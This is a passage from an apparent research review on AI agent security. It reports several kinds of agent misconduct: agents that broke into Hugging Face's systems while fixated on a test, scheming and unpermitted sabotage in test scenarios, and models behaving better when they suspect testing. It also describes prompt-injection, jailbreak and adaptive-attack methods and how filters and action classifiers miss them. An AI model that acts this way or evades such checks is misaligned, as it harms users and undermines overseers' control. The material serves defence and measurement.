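Better evidence may come from the model's training. In July 2026, METR proposed how outside researchers could investigate such cases. According to The Decoder, they would use classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour, and could also remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without the suspect data stops deleting folders, those data probably contributed. However, removing data can also change the model in other ways, so it might have stopped only because it became worse at using the delete tool.

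#### Swapping the model

If a different model leaves the folder alone in the same situation, the cause may be in the original model's weights, whether a backdoor, a habit from training, or poor reading comprehension. But the new model may just be better at resisting injections, in which case the swap would make an injected agent look backdoored. If both models learned from the same poisoned data, they may share a backdoor, and the swap could fail to reveal it.

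### What the tests cannot establish

These tests don't show what anyone intended. Removing the email can show that its text caused the deletion, but not that the sender wanted it. For example, a client might have forwarded a memo in which his office manager told a colleague to delete a folder of unpaid invoices. The assistant would have mistaken data for an instruction, as it does in an attack, but the failure would be intrinsic because there was no attacker. A backdoor can also arise by accident, as Clarke and colleagues found with their training prompt. To establish that an attack took place, investigators need evidence about people, such as whether the sender wrote similar emails to other firms.

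Finding the cause of a harmful act also requires records. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact model version, its settings, a log of changes, and the state of each tool before and after an incident. Public reports usually leave most of this out. In the case of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. The public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised that they were malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders cannot judge how well the fix addressed the cause without the logs.

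Storing everything would threaten users' privacy, so developers delete logs after a time. Ezell and colleagues give Anthropic's default period as 30 days. If an email causes the assistant to save a false note, and the assistant first uses that note two months later, the record of the email may already be gone.

### One organisation's failure, another's attack

Suppose the gaming agent finds another way to lower the number of unpaid invoices. It sends Brandt's billing agent a message with a hidden instruction to cancel the €480 invoice. The architecture practice has an agent with a wrong goal, which is an intrinsic failure. Brandt suffers an indirect prompt injection, and its billing agent needs the same protection as if a human criminal had written the message.

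The break-in at Hugging Face also involved both intrinsic and extrinsic threats. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent. The company did not know which model was responsible and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It closed two weaknesses in how it processed datasets, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, all of which made sense whoever the attacker was.

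Five days later, OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving a test. For OpenAI, the same event called for better alignment, containment and monitoring.

Hugging Face could determine how the models got into its servers by studying them, but finding out why the models did so required access to OpenAI's records. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, whereas METR had estimated that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

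### Who is responsible

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but the incident was still likely to raise questions about liability. Intent matters less when deciding who should pay for the damage or prevent the next incident than when deciding whether someone committed a crime.

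In the case of the injected agent, the person who hid the instruction did wrong. The software company still has a duty to make such attacks harder, and the director must decide whether an assistant that reads strangers' mail should be able to delete folders. David C advises organisations not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A director who knows this and still lets the assistant delete the only copy of the invoices has accepted part of that risk.

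No attacker shares the blame for the misreading and gaming agents, so an inquiry would focus on the company that trained them and the firm that gave them access. An attacker is responsible for the backdoor in the other agent, but the software company may also have been careless about where it got the model.

The company's duty to repair a defect does not excuse the person who exploited it, so it is wrong to classify every attack as only an internal failure. Classifying every attack as only external would let the company blame every failure on an unusual input.

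Responsibility is harder to divide when several agents contribute. Xu and colleagues recommend testing what would have happened if each component had behaved differently. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wrongly says that a folder is obsolete, and the office assistant deletes it without checking. Correcting either mistake would have saved the folder, so both agents are causes under this test. If two companies supplied the agents, the test does not determine how much each company should pay.

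## How failures and resistance to attack are measured

Before the director lets the office assistant pay invoices, she needs to know how often it will make wrong payments when nobody interferes, and how easily an attacker could cause them. Testers can estimate the failure rate by giving the assistant many tasks and counting its mistakes. To judge its resistance to attack, they have to search for the most damaging input, because an attacker will do the same.

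### Average case and worst case

An average-case measurement draws its inputs x from a distribution D that represents the assistant's ordinary work:

average risk = E over x from D of P(failure | x)

A worst-case measurement looks for the highest risk anywhere in A, the set of inputs that an attacker could supply:

worst-case risk = max over x in A of P(failure | x)

If the assistant fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, the firm can expect 10 failures over 10,000 tasks, and the director can weigh the harm they cause against the time the assistant saves. An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

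The expected number of failures is still ten if failures come in clusters, but the 63 per cent depends on attempts being independent. Suppose half of the assistant's tasks are immune to attack and the other half have a 2 per cent chance of failure per attempt. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who tries 100 times on one task succeeds with probability ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 43 per cent. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker repeats the same email or learns from each refusal.

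A test record with no failures is also weaker evidence when there is an attacker. If the assistant completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the director can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1 per cent of such tasks, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent. No similar calculation works for attacks, because the attempts testers made are not a random sample of what an attacker could write. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, describes an automatic search for attacks on its own defence. The search failed, but it had received no signal it could use to improve, and the paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness.

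### Counting failures without an attacker

Simulated tools let testers observe mistakes that would otherwise cost money. Li and colleagues compared 40 benchmarks for agent safety, including ToolEmu, in which a language model makes up the result of every tool call. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours in a real sandbox (a closed-off test system). The safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time, but human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 per cent of the failures that ToolEmu identified. If that share applies to the safest agent, its true failure rate was nearer 16 per cent.

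OpenAgentSafety uses real tools, including a browser and a command line, inside isolated containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 per cent of its safety-relevant tasks, even when the user's request was harmless. Li and colleagues conclude that less realistic tests make agents look safer. This may be true, but the comparison can't separate the effect of realism from that of difficulty, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and the 23.9 per cent is for the best agent only.

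Testers can also annotate traces of finished runs, as Cemri and colleagues did with teams of agents. R-Judge uses 569 such records to test whether language models can recognise risks. GPT-4o was right 74.4 per cent of the time, and most other models did little better than guessing.

Poor recognition of risks is a problem because many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Suppose a judge catches every real failure but also flags 1 per cent of good runs. In the 10,000 tasks above, it would report the ten failures and about 100 false alarms, making the measured failure rate about eleven times the true rate. Li and colleagues list other known biases, including higher scores for longer answers and for the judge's own output. People could find false alarms by checking a sample of flagged runs, but to find missed failures they would also have to check runs that the judge passed.

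Wrong goals may affect an agent's behaviour too rarely in ordinary work to measure, so behavioural tests tempt the agent to break a rule. ODCV-Bench puts agents in 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a legal or ethical rule. In one version of each scenario, the agent is instructed to reach the target, and in the other it only has an incentive to. Estimating how often an agent would break the rule in ordinary work requires multiplying its rate in the tests by the share of ordinary tasks that are tempting. If an agent breaks the rule in 20 per cent of tempting situations, and one task in 1,000 is tempting, it will break the rule in 0.02 per cent of tasks. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the guess about how often temptation arises.

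Small details of a scenario can also change the result. Li and colleagues include a study of scheming (secretly working against one's overseers) in which removing one tool lowered the rate from 59 to 3 per cent. A tester who tried only one of those setups would have found either a serious problem or almost none.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model identifies 60 per cent of test runs as tests and always behaves well in them. If testers observe misbehaviour in 2 per cent of all runs, the rate in the other runs is 0.02/0.4, or 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure would be the better estimate for ordinary use, where the model presumably has less reason to treat a task as a test.

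Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the sabotage scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in at least 11 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they believed a scorer was watching them. Testers can't rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may suspect one without writing it down.

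More realistic scenarios should reduce suspicion, but they also carry risks. When AISI gave its agents real internet access, the agents took unsanctioned actions that reached real people.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, introduced what became a standard test bed for indirect prompt injection. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

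40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly write it, for example in an email. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment to see whether the payment happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language-model judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

AgentDojo reports three numbers: how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker reaches the goal. The first two are useful because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, 24 measured only safety, so they could not have distinguished such an agent from one that completes its tasks safely.

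OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, covers both intrinsic and extrinsic threats. It tests deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour in one environment.

AgentDojo now has over 900 pairings of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), but its built-in attacks have become much less effective. In 2024, they succeeded in up to a quarter of cases against the best agents. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a built-in attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. A company could therefore add a useless filter to that model and truthfully report that almost no attack got through.

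Jailbreaks also become less effective over time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran roughly 50,000 attempts with fixed templates against each model, and 0.17 per cent worked on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. A search that adapted to the models' answers succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent on Fable 5.

Ma and colleagues replaced AgentDojo's fixed injection text with a search for injections that work. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews which injections have succeeded, suggests why, and writes a new one. Its only feedback is whether each injection succeeded, and it is not told which defence the agent uses. With a filter called PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini but only from 0 to 4.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the filter's score depends heavily on the model it is used with.

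How often an attack succeeds also depends on how specific the user's request is. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". When the request named the action, the rate was 63.9 or 43.3 per cent, depending on how much detail the request left open. A benchmark full of precise requests is therefore likely to understate the risk to a firm whose staff mostly give instructions like "deal with the morning's invoices".

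*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most benchmark tasks do not require the agent to make decisions based on what it reads. Real assistants do this constantly, which gives attackers more ways to make a harmful step look like part of the task.

### The attacker moves second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing defences only against fixed attacks can be misleading. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

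The attacks came from four families, which share a loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the best and trying again:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's weights which changes to the text should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its successes and failures.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts.
- Human red-teamers work by hand, and more than 500 took part in a competition.

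MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search method raised it to 96 per cent. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls. The search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with full information.

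On a subset of the scenarios, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants, as a group, 100 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because only one of hundreds of people had to find a working attack. Nasr and colleagues also warn that an attacking program can exploit flaws in an automated judge instead of defeating the defence, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

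They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their percentages therefore don't predict how often an attack in a stranger's email will succeed, but they do show that the original figures came from weak attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. On the model Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time.

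### Stronger attackers against current models

By the autumn of 2026, even attacks written by people had started to become less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker to test whether this meant that developers had solved prompt injection.

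The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test 20 injections, for a total of 320, and the agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts. The target agent works through one of 100 simulated tasks, and the attacker wins if the target makes a particular tool call, unrelated to the task, with almost exactly the right details. The table gives the share of tasks in which the target resisted every attempt.

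| Target | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attacker but lost a third of the tasks when the attacker was a copy of itself. A resistance score therefore applies to a particular target, attacker and budget, and a better attacker can lower it even if the target has not changed.

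These results also allow a rough check on whether attempts are independent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a target that resisted in 34 per cent of tasks after 150 attempts would resist in 0.34^(320/150), or 10 per cent, after 320. This matches the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Gemini 4 Argon, the formula predicts 74 per cent, but the result was 66 per cent, perhaps because the attackers learned as they went. With only 100 tasks, though, the difference could be chance.

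Letting attackers learn from one task to the next had a much larger effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks by Gemini 4 Argon in 35 per cent of tasks when the attacker's list of strategies stayed empty. When the attacker could add each successful method to the list and reuse it, resistance fell to 5 per cent.

The setup makes the targets look weaker than complete products. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences outside the Gemini models, and the unrelated tool calls were harmless, so even a model that could recognise dangerous calls had no reason to refuse them. They argue that an agent still should not make such calls, and that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful one. With the outside defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases with openly malicious goals. An older published attack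 succeeded in 2.

A low attack success rate can also result from a model's weakness. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which runs agents in copies of common business software, found that indirect attacks succeeded 58.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 30.9 per cent against the less capable GPT-OSS-120B. The smaller model did better because it often overlooked the injected text. *INFUSE* (2026), with 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, and Gray Swan's Arena both found that greater capability does not reliably improve resistance.

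### Thousands of attacks, a few techniques

Developers also train models on successful attacks, so it matters how varied those attacks are. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November study by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automatic red-teaming tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks.

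| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks found | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack, even though PISmith looked like the better tool by the usual measures. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 95 per cent on GPT-5-nano, where every fixed attack had failed.

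The researchers explain that a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tends to reuse it. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of rewordings of one trick may teach the model to resist that trick but not others.

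The evidence is weak because there were only 40 test tasks. If the two collections were equally good for training, a gap of at least eight tasks would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The researchers also chose tasks that simple attacks could already break on the original model, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

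*AutoPI* (2026) found a similar concentration by labelling the techniques in successful attacks. For each pair of attacks, it divided the number of techniques found in only one of them by the number found in either. The average was 0.75 for its own tool, compared with 0.60, 0.45 and 0.33 for three others. AutoPI scored higher partly because each of its attacks uses fewer techniques, which leaves less room for overlap.

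A developer who reports that an agent withstood 10,000 attacks should also report how many techniques those attacks covered. The Waterloo team's system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. On AgentDojo, fewer than 0.5 per cent of off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against agents trained this way, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

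### Whether benchmarks agree

If a model does well on one safety benchmark, the director might hope that it will do well on others. Li and colleagues checked this with 12 models and four benchmarks: AgentHarm for harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent for injection, and ODCV-Bench for breaking rules to meet a target. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

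W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the benchmarks and the average total. W was 0.10, no higher than random rankings would give. The table shows the share of unsafe results on each benchmark for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
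| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

The AgentDojo column is hard to believe because it implies that every injection worked on three of the strongest models. *DTap*, using its own attacks, measured an attack success rate of 9.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates in the column may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus "security", but AgentDojo's security function checks whether the attacker reached the goal. If their "security" score was the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded, the column shows the share of attacks that failed.

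Li and colleagues defend the column by arguing that capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and that the ranking was similar across most of AgentDojo's environments. But this similarity doesn't show that the ranking is in the right order, because a reversed ranking would be just as consistent.

If this is a mistake, correcting it would change the main result. The formula, applied to the rounded figures for the 11 models with complete data, gives about 0.15 with the column as printed and about 0.45 with it reversed. The published value is 0.10, which may reflect a different treatment of ties. Roughly half of the agreement in the reversed case would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the worst model on all four benchmarks. InjecAgent adds almost nothing either way, because ten of the 11 models scored zero.

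The benchmark results still conflict whichever way the column is read. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely carried out harmful requests but broke rules in 45 per cent of the ODCV-Bench runs. Llama 4 Maverick, which could not complete AgentHarm, was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, at 42 per cent, but one of the best on ODCV-Bench, at 16 per cent. This is unsurprising, since refusing a criminal, ignoring a stranger's email and resisting a tempting shortcut are different skills. The director needs a test for each skill, but the study does not show that the results are unrelated.

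### Threats that take weeks

Most tests last one session, while a false note or a backdoor may do nothing for months. Chu mapped the research on this problem by sorting 116 papers into a grid. One side of the grid has seven layers of an agent system: the foundation model, reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. The other has four time classes:

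- The attack takes effect within one call to the model.
- It lasts for one session.
- It builds up across sessions, usually through memory.
- It sits below the level of sessions, in the weights or training data, or has no distinct malicious input at all, as when a model learns a wrong goal.

Some papers belong in several cells, so the grid contains 144 entries. The six cells where the top three layers meet the two slowest classes make up 21 per cent of the grid's 28 cells but hold only nine entries, or 6.3 per cent. Seven cells contain no defence, and three of those contain documented attacks. Chu also found no benchmark for either of the two slowest classes, which would make progress against them impossible to measure.

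Chu classified all the papers alone and treats each count as uncertain by about one. The claim about benchmarks is also too strong. Chu's collection includes BackdoorLLM, which Chu describes as a comprehensive benchmark of eight backdoor strategies, and a backdoor in the weights belongs to the slowest class. Li and colleagues list six benchmarks devoted to memory and stored documents, and *MemoryDojo* has since tracked planted text through later tasks.

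The benchmarks have a clearer gap in testing for slow failures that occur without an attacker. None of the 40 that Li and colleagues studied tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it shortens a long conversation, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox. None systematically measures how an agent's safety changes over extended use, either. Li and colleagues recommend following each agent for at least ten sessions, which would catch rapid drift. A failure that occurs in one session out of 100 would appear in a ten-session test only about 10 per cent of the time, so testers would have to run many copies of the agent to find it.

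## Defences and the threats each one covers

Tests can miss a failure that takes weeks to appear or an attack that nobody has thought of yet, so the director also needs defences that work when the tests miss something. Researchers have studied defences less than attacks. Among the 85 papers on agent security that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1.

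A developer can train the model, screen what it reads, check the actions it requests, or restrict what those actions can do. Training and screening only make failures rarer. Some restrictions can rule failures out, but they usually prevent some useful work too.

### Training the model

Alignment training aims to give a model the right goals. Adversarial training adds examples of attacks so that the model learns to resist them. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, mention SecAlign, which trains on pairs of answers to a prompt x that contains an injection. The safe answer y₊ does the user's task, and the unsafe answer y₋ obeys the injection. SecAlign uses a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which lowers the loss

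L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves the probability of the unsafe one, the bracket rises to ln 4. With β = 1, the loss then falls to 0.22.

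The loss is computed only on prompts in the training set, so minimizing it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist a new kind of injection. That is why a model like MetaSecAlign could resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones.

Training has greatly improved resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test it commissioned, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards, compared with 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so the figures don't show how well the newer ones would resist attacks adapted to them.

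Training can correct a wrong goal, which the other defences can only contain. It nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests of blackmail and sabotage. It is much less useful against a backdoor, because the developer's training examples are unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger.

### Filters and rare attacks

A filter is usually a smaller model that screens text before the agent reads it or after the agent writes it. Because harmful texts are rare, even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms.

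Suppose a filter screens a million incoming texts, and one in 10,000 is malicious. The filter detects 95 per cent of the malicious texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. In general, if b is the share of malicious texts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

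P(malicious | alarm) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Better detection hardly changes this. Even if a filter caught all 100 malicious texts, only 0.99 per cent of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

A person who has to read 10,094 alarms to find 95 attacks will probably stop reading them carefully. If software blocks whatever the filter flags, the firm loses 9,999 harmless texts, some of which may be invoices. An attacker who can try out emails on the filter will also choose one it misses, so the 95 per cent figure applies only to the attacks used to test it.

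A filter for malicious text cannot prevent the assistant from misreading a legitimate invoice or pursuing a wrong goal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers use a related method, altering untrusted text to make its source clearer to the model, which does not involve detection.

### Checking actions before they happen

A check on actions can cover more threats because it applies to what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. In each case, the remedy is to block the action.

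In auto mode, a probe first scans tool results for injections and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. A classifier then reviews actions that could do real damage. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and its second stage reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
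| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The column on harmless actions comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The other column comes from only 52 examples, so the true figure for both stages could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an office assistant's classifier might treat "deal with the morning's invoices" as permission to delete the folder.

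If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2 per cent of the alarms would be real at these rates. That is acceptable here because a false alarm does little harm, as the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. If each false alarm ended the session instead, 55 per cent of tasks with 200 checked actions would end early (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

None of the 720 attempts by Trajectory Labs succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because almost none had succeeded without it. The results for OpenAI's similar Auto-review mode are more informative, as it reduced the success rate of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

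### Asking the user

Many agents ask the user before they take a risky step. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

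The human reviewers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells auto mode.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though this may partly be because a plan gives them more to disagree with. An assistant could ask the office manager to approve a list of the morning's payments, with the payees' names and any unfamiliar accounts, instead of interrupting her for each one. Her approval would not protect against a jailbreak, because in that case she would be the attacker.

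### Separating the plan from the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a more flexible design, which CaMeL uses, the model writes a program before it sees any outside data, and ordinary software then runs the program.

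To apply such a design to the printer payment, suppose the director keeps a list of suppliers with their account numbers and agreed prices, and only she can edit it. The office manager again asks the assistant to pay Brandt for the repair if the invoice amount is right.

1. A "privileged" model receives the standing instructions, the director's rule, the tool list and the request. It receives no mail.
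2. The model writes a program, shown here in simplified form:

```python
supplier = suppliers.get("Brandt, printer repair")
emails = mail.search("Brandt invoice")
billed = reader("amount billed for the repair", emails, answer=Euros)
unpaid = bookkeeping.is_open("Brandt, printer repair")
if billed == supplier.price and unpaid:
    bank.pay(supplier.account, supplier.price)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source. The supplier list counts as trusted and the emails as untrusted.
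4. A second, "quarantined" model (`reader` in the program) reads the emails. It has no tools and can return only an amount, in this case €480.
5. The bookkeeping agent replies that the invoice is open.
6. Before the payment, the interpreter checks that the account number and the amount come from a trusted source and that the amount is no more than €1,000. Both come from the director's list, so the bank pays Brandt.

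The stranger's email demanding €950 may completely fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong amount. If it returns €950, the amounts don't match and the firm pays nobody. Let u be all the untrusted content, including the bookkeeping agent's reply. Whatever u contains,

payment(u) ∈ {nothing, €480 to Brandt}

This holds no matter how the stranger words the email, as long as the interpreter and the supplier list are sound. But a forged invoice for €480 and a false reply from the bookkeeping agent could still make the firm pay Brandt twice. A stricter policy would also treat the decision to pay as untrusted, because an email helped determine it, and would require the office manager's approval first.

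The supplier list matters because, in the original version of this task, Brandt's account number came from a note the assistant had copied from an email, and the interpreter would have blocked any payment to that account.

### A wrong plan from trusted instructions

The guarantee covers only the influence of untrusted content. If the privileged model thinks the office manager means the other Brandt, it will write "Brandt, paper" in the first line. The program may then pay the wrong company, and every value will pass the check because it comes from the director's list. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that their own design has the same limit, because models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

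A misaligned model can also write a harmful program. If training has taught it to keep the number of unpaid invoices low, it might leave out the comparison with the agreed price and pay every supplier on the list. The interpreter won't block this plan, because no outsider has influenced it. Separation does let a person or another program inspect the whole plan before it runs, but an inspector who doesn't know which Brandt the office manager meant will find nothing wrong with the first plan.

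CaMeL also trusts the user, so it does not prevent jailbreaks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer. A summary could therefore repeat an attacker's instruction to the office manager, who might follow it herself. Separation helps against a backdoor if the trigger is in an email, because the privileged model never reads the email, but not if the trigger is a date or a phrase in an ordinary request.

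### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are easy to plan in advance. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data are d. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if at least one sequence solves it whatever the data:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

The task "Forward Brandt's latest invoice to the bookkeeping agent" meets this condition because the steps are the same whatever the invoice contains. Tasks like "Do everything on my to-do list" do not meet it, because the agent has to let some information from untrusted text affect its plan, which an attacker can try to exploit.

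Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have the same problem at almost every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for the situations the agent might encounter. An attacker cannot add a branch but can disguise the screen so that the agent takes the wrong one, for example one that leads to a malicious website.

Seip and colleagues instead mask the privileged model's entire screenshot, then use fixed rules to uncover the parts that only the site's operator or the application controls, such as menus. If a rule is missing, the agent has less information, which doesn't help the attacker.

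The privileged model can include a value from a masked area in its answer to the user without reading it. The value must pass an independent check before the model can read it or use it in a consequential action. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends "termcolor". A component that has not seen the post uses trusted sources to work out which names to expect. Ordinary software then compares the name in the post with the expected names. An attacker who controls the post can make this comparison fail but cannot use the post to argue for a different package.

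On one set of tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, this agent completed 86.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.5 per cent for the design from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and no attack succeeded. The tests assume that the user's request is harmless and that nobody has broken into a trusted site, so they don't cover a case like the changed price on Brandt's website.

### Checking where data may flow

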